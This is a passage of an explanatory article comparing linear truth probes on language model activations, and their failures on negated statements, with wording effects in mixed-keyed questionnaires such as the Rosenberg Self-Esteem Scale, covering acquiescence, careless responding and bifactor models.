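# Wording effects and the dimensions of truth in language model activations

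## Truth probes, questionnaires and the problem they share

A truth probe is a small classifier that sorts statements into true and false using only a language model's internal activations as it processes them. Researchers build these probes to find out whether a model keeps some internal record of what is true, and they hope to catch cases where its output departs from that record. Early probes did well on affirmative sentences but badly on sentences containing "not". Survey researchers have had a similar problem for much longer. When a questionnaire mixes positively and negatively worded questions about a single trait, the answers often fall into two clusters that follow the wording. In both fields, researchers expected one dimension and found two, and it is hard to tell whether the second reflects something real about the model or respondent, or only the wording.

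### From a sentence to a truth direction

"Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" are both true, but they differ in polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. The second sentence without the "not" is its base proposition, "Paris is in Australia". The negated sentence is true because its base proposition is false, so any method that ignores the "not" will get it wrong.

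A language model breaks a sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer computes a token's new list only from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. If "Paris" comes before "Australia" in a sentence, the activation at "Paris" holds no information about "Australia". Researchers therefore usually read the activation at the last token, often the full stop. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly examines a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

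To train a probe one needs statements with known labels. Poulis and colleagues used 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and as many negated ones. They trained on 70% of each set and tested on the other 30%. At each layer they subtracted the average activation and then fitted a list of weights, *w*, so that

p(true) = σ(*w* · *h*)

where *h* is the centred activation, *w* · *h* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *w* until the result is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. The language model itself stays as it was.

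Geometrically, each activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe is a flat surface that cuts the space in two, and *w* is the arrow at right angles to that surface. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the truth direction as this arrow. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a simpler method, subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The two directions can differ when another feature overlaps with truth in the activations, because the fitted probe tilts away from that feature to reduce errors, while the difference of averages does not. A truth direction therefore depends on the sentences and the method used to find it.

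The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A probe with a value of 0 ranks every false statement above every true one, so unlike a probe at chance, it becomes perfect if the sign of *w* is reversed. Accuracy, the share of statements on the correct side of the cut, also drops below chance when a probe inverts, but it depends on where the cut lies.

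Probes can separate true from false statements because of what the model learned in training. Bao and colleagues checked this by filling a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, since a probe with thousands of weights and about a thousand training sentences might find a truth direction in any activations. On unseen statements about animals, their four kinds of probe reached AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random weights, while all four reached 1.0 on the trained model.

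### The probes that failed on "not"

Two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), first raised the negation problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They started from probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained them on several topics, such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and tested them on a topic left out of the training. These probes were small neural networks with several layers, which made them more flexible than linear probes. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt them for Meta's LLaMA 30b, got similarly good results, and then negated some of the test sentences, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

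Probes trained only on affirmative sentences about other topics classified 81 to 83% of the scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41% of the negated facts. For statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56% with negation. Five of the six scores on negated statements were below chance.

In a second round, the training set also included the affirmative version of every negated fact in the test, along with 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts still reached only 53 to 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably picked up some property that coincides with truth in the training sentences but not in others. Their candidates included "true and commonly believed" and "true and contains no negation".

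Four sentences about Paris are enough to show how this can happen.

| Statement | Polarity | Base proposition | Statement as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | affirmative | true | true |
| Paris is in Australia | affirmative | false | false |
| Paris is not in France | negated | true | false |
| Paris is not in Australia | negated | false | true |

The last two columns are identical in the first two rows, so a probe trained on such rows could track either column and score perfectly. Only its results on the negated rows show which one it tracks.

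A second method in the same study, contrast-consistent search, failed in a different way. Collin Burns and colleagues had introduced the method, which uses no truth labels. It looks for a score that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one and lie far from one half. A score that tracks truth would meet this requirement, but so would one that tracks only whether a sentence contains "not". At the last layer, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each group was true. Their accuracy was 55%. The method includes a normalisation step meant to hide the grammatical form, but it failed to do so.

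Later work explained much of the failure. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace, along different directions for affirmative and negated sentences. The failure also varies with the model and the layer. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements from six topics and tested them on the negations. Transfer failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six for the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though they used a lenient threshold for success, any AUROC above 0.5. Poulis and colleagues found both outcomes inside one model. In layers 4 to 10, the probe trained on affirmative sentences scored close to 0 on negated ones, so its predictions were almost completely inverted. In the middle layers, a probe trained the same way worked on both.

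### Questionnaire items, factors and loadings

Nobody can observe self-esteem directly, so psychologists ask people a series of questions, called items, that together form a scale, and add up the answers. One of the most widely used scales is the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale, which has five positively worded items and five negatively worded ones. In *Ethnic-Racial Identity and Self-Esteem as Predictors of Life Satisfaction*, a study of young Asian American adults, participants rated each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). One positive item reads "I take a positive attitude toward myself", and one negative item reads "All in all, I am inclined to feel that I am a failure".

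The second item is reverse-keyed, so agreement with it indicates less of the trait. Scale builders include such items partly to offset acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever they read. Before adding up the answers, researchers recode these items so that a high number always means more self-esteem. On a four-point format they subtract the answer from 5, so someone who answers 4 to the first item and 1 to the second gets 4 on both. On a five-point format they subtract it from 6. *Associated factors and cultivation strategies of positive social mentality among college students* (2026) did not recode several negatively worded items, so four of its six composite scores for background factors mixed answers that point in opposite directions.

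Recoding assumes that the failure item is the positive item turned upside down. Factor analysis puts that assumption under pressure. It starts from the fact that answers to different items correlate across people, and explains the correlations by an unobserved variable, a factor, on which people differ. In the simplest model a person's answer to item *j* is

*x*ⱼ = λⱼ *f* + *e*ⱼ

where *f* is the person's standing on the factor, λⱼ is the loading, or how strongly the item depends on the factor, and *e*ⱼ is whatever is peculiar to that item. If all the variables are on a standard scale, the model predicts that the correlation between two items equals the product of their loadings.

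Suppose a self-esteem questionnaire has five items worded in each direction, and that after recoding, any two items with the same wording direction correlate at 0.5 and any two with opposite directions at 0.3. One factor cannot produce this pattern, because correlations of 0.5 within each group require every loading to be about 0.71, which would make the correlations across the groups 0.5 as well. Two factors, one for each group, fit if they correlate with each other at 0.6, since 0.71 × 0.6 × 0.71 is about 0.3. Recoding does not remove the need for a second factor, because it changes only the sign of the correlations across the groups, not their size. If the reverse-keyed items were mirror images of the others, one factor would be enough, and they would load on it negatively before recoding and positively after.

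Real scales often look like the two-factor case. Rosenberg designed his scale to measure one thing, but some early analysts found that the positive and negative items formed separate factors, as García-Batista, Guerra-Peña and colleagues (2021) recount in *Using Constrained Factor Mixture Analysis to Validate Mixed-Worded Psychological Scales*. *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale* reports an extreme case, a scale that began with 40 items on bad habits of thinking. When two factors were extracted, the negatively keyed items all loaded mainly on one and the positively keyed items on the other, except for one item that loaded on neither.

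### Content and form

In a questionnaire, content is what the items are meant to measure, such as a person's self-esteem, or two related traits if self-esteem turns out to be two things. Form is an item's wording and any effect that wording has on the answer regardless of the trait. For a truth probe, content is the claim a statement makes about the world and whether that claim is correct. Form is how the statement is worded, above all its polarity. The two settings are not quite parallel even at this level, because we can check in an atlas whether Paris is in France but have no answer key for a respondent's self-esteem.

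A second dimension might reflect content, form or both. People who rarely think well of themselves may not be the same people who often think badly of themselves, a difference in content, and analysts have accordingly given the two Rosenberg factors names like self-confidence and self-deprecation. The dimension might instead reflect form, as when some respondents overlook a negation or a probe responds only to the word "not". It can also reflect both, as does a direction that tracks the base proposition in the table above. That direction reflects knowledge, since grammar alone does not connect Paris with France, but its relation to the truth of the whole sentence reverses between affirmative and negated sentences, so a description of that relation has to mention form.

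*Represented but misread* (2026) reports such a direction in two base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. A probe trained on simple statements ranked negated geographic statements the wrong way round because it tracked whether the city and country belong together and ignored the negation. Other probes on the same two models read the truth of the negated statements without error, so the models encoded that information in a different direction.

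A probe that appears to detect the association between Paris and France may instead detect the model's estimate of how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark point out that the relation between this estimate and truth can also reverse with negation. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns France a higher probability than any other country, though it makes the sentence false. Across their city statements, the correlation between truth and text probability was 0.85 for affirmative sentences and −0.63 for negated ones. A probe that had learned only which texts are probable would therefore look good on the affirmative sentences and inverted on the negated ones.

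Wording alone can also explain a classifier's accuracy, though how well depends on the sentences. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers only on the words and letter sequences of the statements, without a language model. They got 46% of affirmative and 45% of negated city statements right, close to chance, so a probe that does well within either set must be using more than surface wording. On statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", the same approach got 99% right, presumably because statements that start with a large number are usually true. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", it got every statement wrong, so surface cues alone can produce a perfect inversion.

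Survey data can be just as misleading. *Distorted correlations among censored data* gives the example of two extraversion items, "Am the life of the party" and "Am a very private person". Someone of middling extraversion may firmly reject both, giving the same lowest answer to each item as people at one extreme of the trait. This weakens the negative correlation between oppositely keyed items. The items can then split into separate factors because of how extreme they are, even though everyone answered carefully and only one trait is at work.

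Comparing the items with an outside measure does not easily settle the matter either. The researchers behind the Epistemic Vice Scale correlated their two groups of items with a measure of conspiracist thinking, and decided beforehand that a large gap would point to response bias. The correlations were 0.64 for the positively keyed items and 0.22 for the negatively keyed ones, but two groups of items that measured different things could also produce a gap that large. García-Batista and colleagues complain more generally that when a factor model adds a "method factor" for wording, the estimates give no clear way to tell whether that factor has captured wording, a narrower part of the trait or some combination.

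A questionnaire with only positive items will often yield a single factor, and a probe given only affirmative statements will often yield a single, very accurate direction. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* is right that leaving out a questionnaire's reverse-keyed items hides the question of how many dimensions there are without removing it. Levinstein and Herrmann found the same for probes when they included negated statements.

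## Acquiescence, careless answering and misread negation

At least four processes can make oppositely worded items appear to measure different things. Some respondents agree with whatever they read, some stop reading closely, and some miss the word "not". Others read carefully but reject both items in a pair because the items are not true opposites. Any of these processes can split a questionnaire into two factors, so the split alone is not enough to identify which one caused it, and individual answers are more informative.

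### How each process shows in the answers

The item "I am happy" has a polar opposite, "I am sad", and a negation, "I am not happy". The table shows what the answers to these three items would be, in that order, if a single process fully controlled the answers.

| Process | A happy person | An unhappy person | Someone in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answers to exact opposites | yes, no, no | no, yes, yes | undecided on all three |
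| Acquiescence | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| Careless answering | yes, yes, yes | no, no, no | undecided on all three |
| Overlooked "not" | yes, no, yes | no, yes, no | undecided on all three |
| Careful answers to items that are not opposites | yes, no, no | no, yes, yes | no, no, yes |

Acquiescence pushes people's answers towards "yes" regardless of where they stand on the trait being measured. Some people lean towards "no" instead, and researchers treat them as the low end of the same tendency. According to Samuel Messick's encyclopedia article *Response Sets*, acquiescence operates mainly when people lack knowledge or certainty, so vague items should bring it out. It should also carry over to questionnaires on other subjects.

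Careless answering, as the term is used here, is systematic rather than random. *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items* (Schmitt and Stults, 1985) describes a respondent who reads a few items, infers what the questionnaire is about and answers the rest in the same way. A student who thinks well of a teacher might mark 4 out of 5 for every item, including the criticisms. A student who thinks badly of the teacher might mark 2 throughout and so reject the criticisms, which means the direction of the contradiction depends on the trait being measured.

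This difference can help distinguish carelessness from acquiescence. *Double agreement with reversed items* examined answers to a version of the Dogmatism Scale that included opposites of the original items. People often agreed with both an item and its opposite. Careless respondents who disagreed with the original items would also have rejected the opposites, but the people who disagreed most with the originals seldom did so. The tendency to agree also carried over somewhat to unrelated attitude items. The paper therefore favours acquiescence as the explanation.

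The test works less well when most respondents are on the same side of the trait. If nearly everyone is happy, nearly all the careless respondents will say yes to every item and look like yea-sayers.

Someone who overlooks a "not" answers the base proposition, much as the inverted probes did in the previous section. This affects only negated items, so a polar opposite such as "I am sad" still gets a sensible answer. The error should also be more common among weak readers. *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024) calls this the lack-of-skills explanation, because it assumes that some respondents cannot handle the mixture of wordings. A study that García-Batista and colleagues summarise gives it some support, since children and adolescents who answered inconsistently were poorer readers and had lower reasoning scores. But weak readers may also be less attentive,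 and if every reverse-keyed item contains a negation, carelessness and a missed "not" produce identical answers. To separate them, a questionnaire also needs reverse-keyed items that are polar opposites.

Items that are not true opposites, like the two extraversion items in the previous section, cause contradictions without any error by the respondent. Most people would probably reject both "I am worthless" and "I am excellent". The sign of this problem is that people in the middle of the trait reject both items, including those who read carefully. *Why FA with negatively keyed items fail* (Barchard and Russell, 2021) describes the extreme case, in which each item covers only half of the dimension, so every extravert gets the same lowest score on an introversion item. Different items might help where clearer instructions would not.

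García-Batista and colleagues say that inattention, acquiescence and difficulty with an item all produce the same observed logical inconsistency. That is right for one person's answers to one pair of items. The three causes produce different patterns only across people at different levels of the trait, and researchers usually have to estimate those levels from the same questionnaire.

### The response equation

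The factor model in the previous section had no term for acquiescence. With one added, person *i*'s answer to item *j* is

*x*ᵢⱼ = μⱼ + *k*ⱼ λⱼ *f*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where μⱼ is the item's average answer, *k*ⱼ is its key (+1 for a positively keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one), and *a*ᵢ is the person's tendency to agree. The loading λⱼ, the trait *f*ᵢ and the error *e*ᵢⱼ are as before. Both *f* and *a* average zero across people. The key multiplies the trait but not acquiescence, and everything that follows depends on this.

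Recoding a reverse-keyed item, here by subtracting the answer from 5, changes every term.

| Term | Positively keyed item | Reverse-keyed item, raw | Reverse-keyed item, recoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item average | μ | μ | 5 − μ |
| Trait | +λ*f* | −λ*f* | +λ*f* |
| Acquiescence | +*a* | +*a* | −*a* |
| Error | +*e* | +*e* | −*e* |

The sign of the error doesn't matter, because errors are positive as often as they are negative. Recoding gives the trait terms the same sign, but it also gives the acquiescence terms opposite signs.

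Balancing positively and negatively keyed items can cancel the effect of acquiescence on a total score. Suppose a person's tendency to agree adds half a point to every raw answer. With ten positively keyed items, it raises the total by five points. With five items keyed each way, it adds 2.5 points on the positively keyed items and subtracts 2.5 on the negatively keyed items after recoding, leaving the total unchanged. The cancellation is exact only if acquiescence shifts every item equally, which it may not do if some items are vaguer than others or if people's answers are already at the end of the scale.

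The correlations do not benefit in the same way. Put all items on a standard scale, give them equal loadings, and assume that acquiescence is unrelated to the trait. If *A* is the variance of acquiescence, then after recoding

- two items with the same key correlate at λ² + *A*
- two items with opposite keys correlate at λ² − *A*

In the earlier self-esteem example, items correlated at 0.5 within each wording direction and at 0.3 across directions. Two factors that correlate at 0.6 fit this pattern, but so does one trait with λ² = 0.4 and *A* = 0.1. A tendency to agree that accounts for only a tenth of the variance in each item can therefore make a single trait look like two, even on a questionnaire whose total scores are free of acquiescence.

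A balanced key also allows researchers to estimate acquiescence. They average each person's raw answers to the positive items, do the same for the reverse-keyed items, and compare the two averages. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, start from a version of the equation in which all loadings equal 1. Half the difference between the averages then estimates the trait, measured from the midpoint of the answer scale, and half their sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias. The covariance of the two averages equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so its sign shows which is larger. Among 20,993 people who took a 300-item personality inventory, the averages correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82 on the five traits. The trait clearly dominated, and bias made up 9 to 16% of the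 variation between people. (Among language models the correlations were positive.)

Even a modest bias can distort comparisons with an outside measure. *True or False* (2024) examined a questionnaire with three positively keyed and three reverse-keyed items for each of 18 social and emotional skills. Correlations with scores on a language and mathematics test were almost twice as large for the reverse-keyed items, and correcting for acquiescence brought the two sets closer together. In the equation, a positively keyed total contains +*a* and a recoded reverse-keyed total contains −*a*. If people who agree readily also tend to do worse on tests, +*a* lowers the measured correlation between skills and achievement, and −*a* raises it. This finding is a reason for caution about the Epistemic Vice Scale, whose two groups of items also correlated very differently with an outside measure.

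The other three processes need changes to the equation. For a careless respondent, *k* is in effect +1 on every item. For someone who misses a "not", *k* becomes +1 only on the misread items. When items are not true opposites, no choice of *k* makes the equation fit, because the relation between trait and answer is no longer a straight line. Beyond some point on the trait, everyone gives the same answer.

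### How few careless respondents it takes

Schmitt and Stults ran a simulation to find how many careless respondents would create a factor made up of negative items. They took correlations from three real sets of 30 items, including one that combined the Rosenberg scale with a job satisfaction questionnaire, and generated answers for 400 simulated respondents on a seven-point scale. Four, eight or twelve of the items were negative. They recoded those items for all but a random 5, 10, 15 or 20% of respondents, which has the same effect as those respondents reading the negative items as positive.

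With no careless respondents, the negative items loaded on several factors according to their content. With 5% careless respondents, they began to cluster, though probably not enough for a researcher to notice. At 10%, or 40 people out of 400, they typically defined the first and largest factor, and at 15% all of them loaded on it. The results were similar for all three sets of correlations, and the number of negative items had little effect on whether the factor appeared.

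Factor analysis of this kind searches for whatever factors the data suggest. Woods (2006), in *Careless Responding to Reverse-Worded Items*, asked whether carelessness would also mislead researchers who tested a one-factor model specified in advance. She simulated answers to 23 yes/no items from a single trait, made ten of the items reverse-worded, and switched the answers to all ten for a chosen share of respondents. She ran 1,000 simulations for each condition, and the table gives her averages for samples of 1,000 people. The fit index compares a model with one in which the items are unrelated. Its best possible value is 1, and researchers commonly look for at least 0.95.

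| Careless respondents | Fit of one factor | Fit of two factors | Correlation between the two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

Woods concluded that researchers would probably keep the one-factor model at 5% and reject it from about 10%. The two-factor model fitted well throughout, even though only one trait had produced the answers, so good fit is not evidence of a second trait.

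A little algebra explains why so few people matter. Suppose a positive item and a recoded negative item have covariance *c* among careful respondents. Careless respondents get the wrong sign on the negative item, so among them the covariance is −*c*. If they make up a share *p* of the sample and answers centre on the middle of the scale, the overall covariance is

(1 − *p*)*c* + *p*(−*c*) = (1 − 2*p*)*c*

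Ten per cent carelessness therefore weakens the link between the two groups of items by about 20%. For a pair of negative items, both signs are wrong and the errors cancel, so the covariance within the group stays at *c*. The correlations in Woods's table fall somewhat faster than the formula predicts, but the formula is only approximate for her items, which were yes/no questions, some of which nearly everyone would answer the same way.

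The effect grows when answers lean to one side. In Schmitt and Stults's simulation, the average answer was 5 on positive items and 3 on negative ones. After recoding, careful respondents averaged about 5 on the negative items and careless ones about 3. The careless minority therefore scored low on all the negative items, which made those items correlate with one another independently of any trait. Answers to real questionnaires are often lopsided too, since most people rate themselves favourably.

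Neither simulation establishes that carelessness caused the second factor in any real questionnaire, as Schmitt and Stults stress. The rates of carelessness they assume are at least plausible, since García-Batista and colleagues cite estimates that between 4 and 20% of respondents answer positive and negative items inconsistently. Schmitt and Stults suggest finding and deleting such people before the analysis, for example someone whose answers are mostly 5s and 6s but whose recoded answers to negative items are 2s and 3s. But if the items do measure two traits, some careful people will be high on one and low on the other, and deleting them removes the evidence for the second trait.

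### The F scale and the argument over response styles

Concern about acquiescence began with school and university tests. In the 1940s the psychologist Lee Cronbach defined a response set as a tendency to answer differently from how one would if the same content came in another form. On a true–false examination, a student who marks "true" when in doubt will get many true statements right without knowing the answer, so Cronbach expected the false statements to separate strong students from weak ones better. He proposed measuring how far each person favours "true" over "false" and checking whether this is consistent across parts of the test, because a general preference for "true" could affect everyone equally. Cronbach regarded response sets mainly as a threat to validity and recommended multiple-choice questions where possible.

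This technical worry became a public dispute with the F scale, which Theodor Adorno and colleagues published in *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950) as a measure of susceptibility to fascism. Agreement with any item counted as authoritarian. *The Use of Covariance Structure Analysis for the Exploration of Acquiescence* (Jordan, 1977) recounts that Adorno and colleagues knew of the danger and had written some items keyed the other way, but these correlated poorly with the total score and were dropped during revision. One possible reason, based on the response equation, is that when most items are positively keyed, the total contains a large +*a*, so a recoded item with −*a* will correlate less strongly with it, however well the item measures authoritarianism.

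Later studies found that F scores correlated with prejudice, rigidity, dogmatism and much else. *The Measurement of Authoritarian Attitudes*, a report from the Educational Testing Service, warned that acquiescence might contribute more to these correlations than the content of the items. Critics tested this idea by writing reversed versions of the scale. In work that Schmitt and Stults cite, a reversed F scale correlated at only 0.20 with the original. Jordan describes a reanalysis of nine such studies by Chapman and Bock (1958), in which acquiescence accounted for 18 to 39% of the reliable variance in the original scale and content for 36 to 52%. The correlation between acquiescence and content accounted for the rest.

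Low correlations with a reversed scale could also mean that the reversals were poor. The F scale's items are sweeping generalisations, and Richard Christie and colleagues wrote more cautious reversals, which someone could accept without contradicting the original. Campbell, Siegman and Rees (1967), in *Direction-of-wording effects in the relationships between scales*, avoided this difficulty by looking at how the direction of wording affects correlations between different scales. Two scales on which agreement raises the score share +*a* even if their subjects are unrelated. Campbell and colleagues found a strong effect for the original F scale that did not depend on any of the reversals being adequate.

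By then Douglas Jackson and Samuel Messick had extended the argument to the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a true–false questionnaire for diagnosing mental disorders. They attributed 25 to 45% of the variance its scales shared to acquiescence. They also saw acquiescence as a response style, a lasting feature of personality worth studying for its own sake.

In "The Great Response-Style Myth" (1965), Leonard Rorer argued that the influence of acquiescence had been greatly exaggerated. Jordan reports that Rorer gave college students both the original MMPI and a version with reversed items. On the two scales that best represented the inventory's main factors, acquiescence accounted for 4% and 5% of the variance, and content for 85% and 69%. Jackson and Messick had compared true-keyed and false-keyed items that also differed in subject matter, so their "acquiescence" factor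 could include content. Rorer's test is better because it largely removed that difference.

Jackson and Messick replied that Rorer's method understated acquiescence. Rorer estimated acquiescence by comparing the original test's correlation with itself on retesting to its correlation with the reversed version. But the two original tests were four weeks apart, while the original and reversed tests were only two weeks apart, which would have narrowed the gap between the correlations. Jordan accepts the criticism but doubts that it could close such a large difference.

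Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, distinguishes a tendency to agree with statements from a tendency to accept many different characteristics as true of oneself. A person with the second tendency would say yes to "I am happy" and "I am sad" but no to "I am not happy". Most of the reversed MMPI items only added a "not", so they could not detect this tendency, because a happy person would also say yes to "I am happy" and no to "I am not happy". Bentler, Jackson and Messick (1971) developed the two-part theory in *Identification of Content and Style*.

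Darrell Bock and colleagues defended the claim more modestly. They also found that acquiescence accounted for little of the variance on two MMPI scales (2% and 5%), but on one of them it correlated with content at 0.47, and that overlap accounted for another 11%. Others limited the claim to particular questionnaires. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* concluded that response bias was a major influence on authoritarianism scales, whose ambiguous items were all scored in one direction, but not on the MMPI.

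Jordan tested the two-part theory on 199 New York undergraduates, using items written in both polar-opposite and negated forms. The theory predicted that the accepting tendency would correlate with impulsiveness and fast answering, but the tendency was small and unrelated to either. The agreeing tendency was strong and correlated with lower verbal ability. It accounted for about twice as much variance among students at a technical college, whose verbal scores were markedly lower, as among the rest. Rorer's small percentages may therefore not hold for people who read less well than his students did.

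## Confirmatory factor models and bifactor models

Researchers need a model of how content and acquiescence combine in an answer before they can divide a questionnaire's variance between the two, as Rorer and his critics did. In a confirmatory factor model, they decide beforehand which factors each item may depend on. The model then predicts how strongly each pair of items should covary, and they compare these predictions with the data. Researchers use at least half a dozen such models for questionnaires with mixed wording. Only some of these models contain a second trait, yet several of them can predict exactly the same correlations.

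### The covariance equation

With several factors, a person's answers to all the items are

*x* = Λ*f* + *e*

where *x* lists the answers, measured from each item's average, *f* lists the person's standing on the factors, and *e* lists the errors. Λ is a table of loadings with one row per item and one column per factor. A zero in Λ means that the item does not depend on that factor, and the models below differ mainly in where they put the zeros.

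If the errors are unrelated to the factors and to one another, the covariances among the items are

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

Here Σ holds the predicted covariance of every pair of items, Φ holds the covariances among the factors, and Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns exchanged. Ψ holds the unique variances, the part of each item's variance that it shares with no other item. When the factors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, Φ is the identity matrix and Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ.

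For a single pair of items, the equation reduces to the products of loadings used earlier. If two items load at 0.8 and 0.6 on different factors that correlate at 0.5, their covariance is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. When more than one factor connects the items, their covariance is the sum of the contributions.

Software adjusts the free parameters in Λ, Φ and Ψ until Σ is as close as possible to the observed covariances. A close match is more impressive when the model has more degrees of freedom, which are the number of distinct variances and covariances minus the number of free parameters. Ten items have 55 distinct variances and covariances, so a model with 20 free parameters has 35 degrees of freedom, or 35 ways it could have failed to fit the data.

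Even perfect data cannot determine a factor's sign. Reversing the sign of every loading on a factor leaves Σ unchanged, so a factor for high self-esteem and one for low self-esteem fit equally well. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024) therefore proves uniqueness only up to the signs and order of the factors.

### The rival models

The table compares six models for a questionnaire with five items worded each way, after recoding.

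| Model | What makes items correlate, besides the main trait | Free parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | nothing | 20 | 35 |
| Two correlated factors | no main trait; each wording has its own factor | 21 | 34 |
| One trait, random intercept | each person's tendency to agree | 21 | 34 |
| One trait, one wording factor | a factor shared by the negative items | 25 | 30 |
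| One trait, correlated errors | a separate covariance for each pair of negative items | 30 | 25 |
| Bifactor | a factor for each wording | 30 | 25 |

The model with correlated errors allows errors to covary, so Ψ can have nonzero entries outside its diagonal. Researchers can free the error covariances among the negative items, as in the table, or among the positive items. Hyland, Boduszek and colleagues (2014), in *A bifactor approach to modelling the Rosenberg Self Esteem Scale*, repeat a common objection to this practice, that an error covariance implies another factor the researcher has not named, and that adding such covariances to improve fit makes results hard to interpret and replicate. Reise, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Is the Bifactor Model a Better Model*, answer that leaving out a large error covariance distorts the loadings. Two items that share a phrase such as "at times"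 may correlate because they ask nearly the same thing, whatever trait they measure. Both points seem right, and together they favour freeing a few covariances for stated reasons over freeing one for every pair of items worded in the same direction.

The random intercept comes from the response equation in the previous section. In an ordinary factor model, the intercept μⱼ is an item's average answer and is the same for everyone. Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman, in *Random intercept item factor analysis* (2006), considered this too restrictive for questionnaires and let the intercept vary from person to person, making it μⱼ + *a*ᵢ. The term *a* is a factor that is uncorrelated with the trait and has a loading of exactly 1 on every raw item. Its variance is the only extra parameter. After recoding, its loadings are +1 on the positive items and −1 on the negative ones.

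*Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* points out that the random intercept makes sense only for scales with reverse-keyed items. If every item is keyed in the same direction, a person who agrees readily and a person with a lot of the trait both give high answers throughout, and the model has little information to distinguish them.

In the bifactor model, each item loads on the trait and on the group factor for its wording, and all three factors are uncorrelated. Hyland and colleagues find this attractive because it keeps Rosenberg's single trait while accounting for the two clusters that analysts keep finding. Michael Eid and colleagues proposed dropping one group factor, which gives the table's model with one wording factor. The items without a group factor then define the trait. If these are the positive items, "self-esteem" means whatever the positive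 items have in common, and the wording factor contains whatever else the negative items share.

### Six items with several explanations

Suppose a questionnaire has three positive and three negative items, all recoded and on a standard scale. Each loads at 0.7 on the trait and at 0.4 on the group factor for its wording. The bifactor model then predicts two correlations:

- within a wording, 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.65
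- across wordings, 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

As in the earlier self-esteem example, one factor cannot reproduce this pattern, but two correlated factors reproduce it exactly. Each item needs a loading of √0.65, or about 0.81, on the factor for its wording, and the factors need to correlate at 0.49/0.65, or about 0.75. The correlation across wordings is then 0.81 × 0.75 × 0.81 = 0.49. The unique variances are 0.35 in both models. Because the models predict the same Σ, no fit index can distinguish them by how closely they match the data. The two-factor model describes two related constructs, such as self-confidence and self-deprecation, while the other can describe one construct plus two effects of wording.

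This agreement holds whenever the ratio of trait loading to group loading is the same for all items with a given wording, because the bifactor model can then be rewritten as two correlated factors. Two positively correlated factors can always be rewritten as a bifactor model, so they are a special case of it, and the bifactor model will fit any such data at least as well.

A model with one wording factor also reproduces the correlations. In this model, the positive items load at 0.81 on the trait, and the negative items load at 0.61 on the trait and 0.53 on the wording factor. A model with correlated errors reproduces the correlations too, with the same trait loadings and a covariance of 0.28 between the errors of each pair of negative items.

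Unlike the two group factors, acquiescence lowers the correlation across wordings, because recoding the negative items gives its loadings opposite signs. If a single acquiescence factor replaces the group factors, with loadings of +0.4 on the positive items and −0.4 on the recoded negative ones, the correlation within a wording stays at 0.65, but the correlation across wordings falls to 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33. A correlation of 0.49 across wordings is also consistent with acquiescence. A trait loading of about 0.75 and acquiescence loadings of about ±0.28 give 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65 within a wording and 0.57 − 0.08 = 0.49 across wordings.

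Researchers can distinguish acquiescence from two correlated factors if the items load unequally on the trait. Suppose acquiescence adds 0.08 to the covariance of every pair with the same wording and subtracts 0.08 from every pair with opposite wordings. Items that load at 0.8 on the trait then correlate at 0.72 within a wording and 0.56 across wordings, a ratio of 0.78. Items that load at 0.5 correlate at 0.33 and 0.17, a ratio of 0.52. Two correlated factors predict the same ratio for strong and weak items, because the correlation between the factors scales every cross-wording pair equally. Both models have 34 degrees of freedom on a ten-item scale, so they have the same number of free parameters. The comparison assumes that acquiescence shifts all items equally, but vague items may be both weaker measures of the trait and more open to acquiescence.

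### How much of a total score reflects the trait

A second factor may be real and still too small to matter for someone who only wants a total score. Researchers use two numbers to judge this. Explained common variance is the share of the variance common to the items that comes from the general factor:

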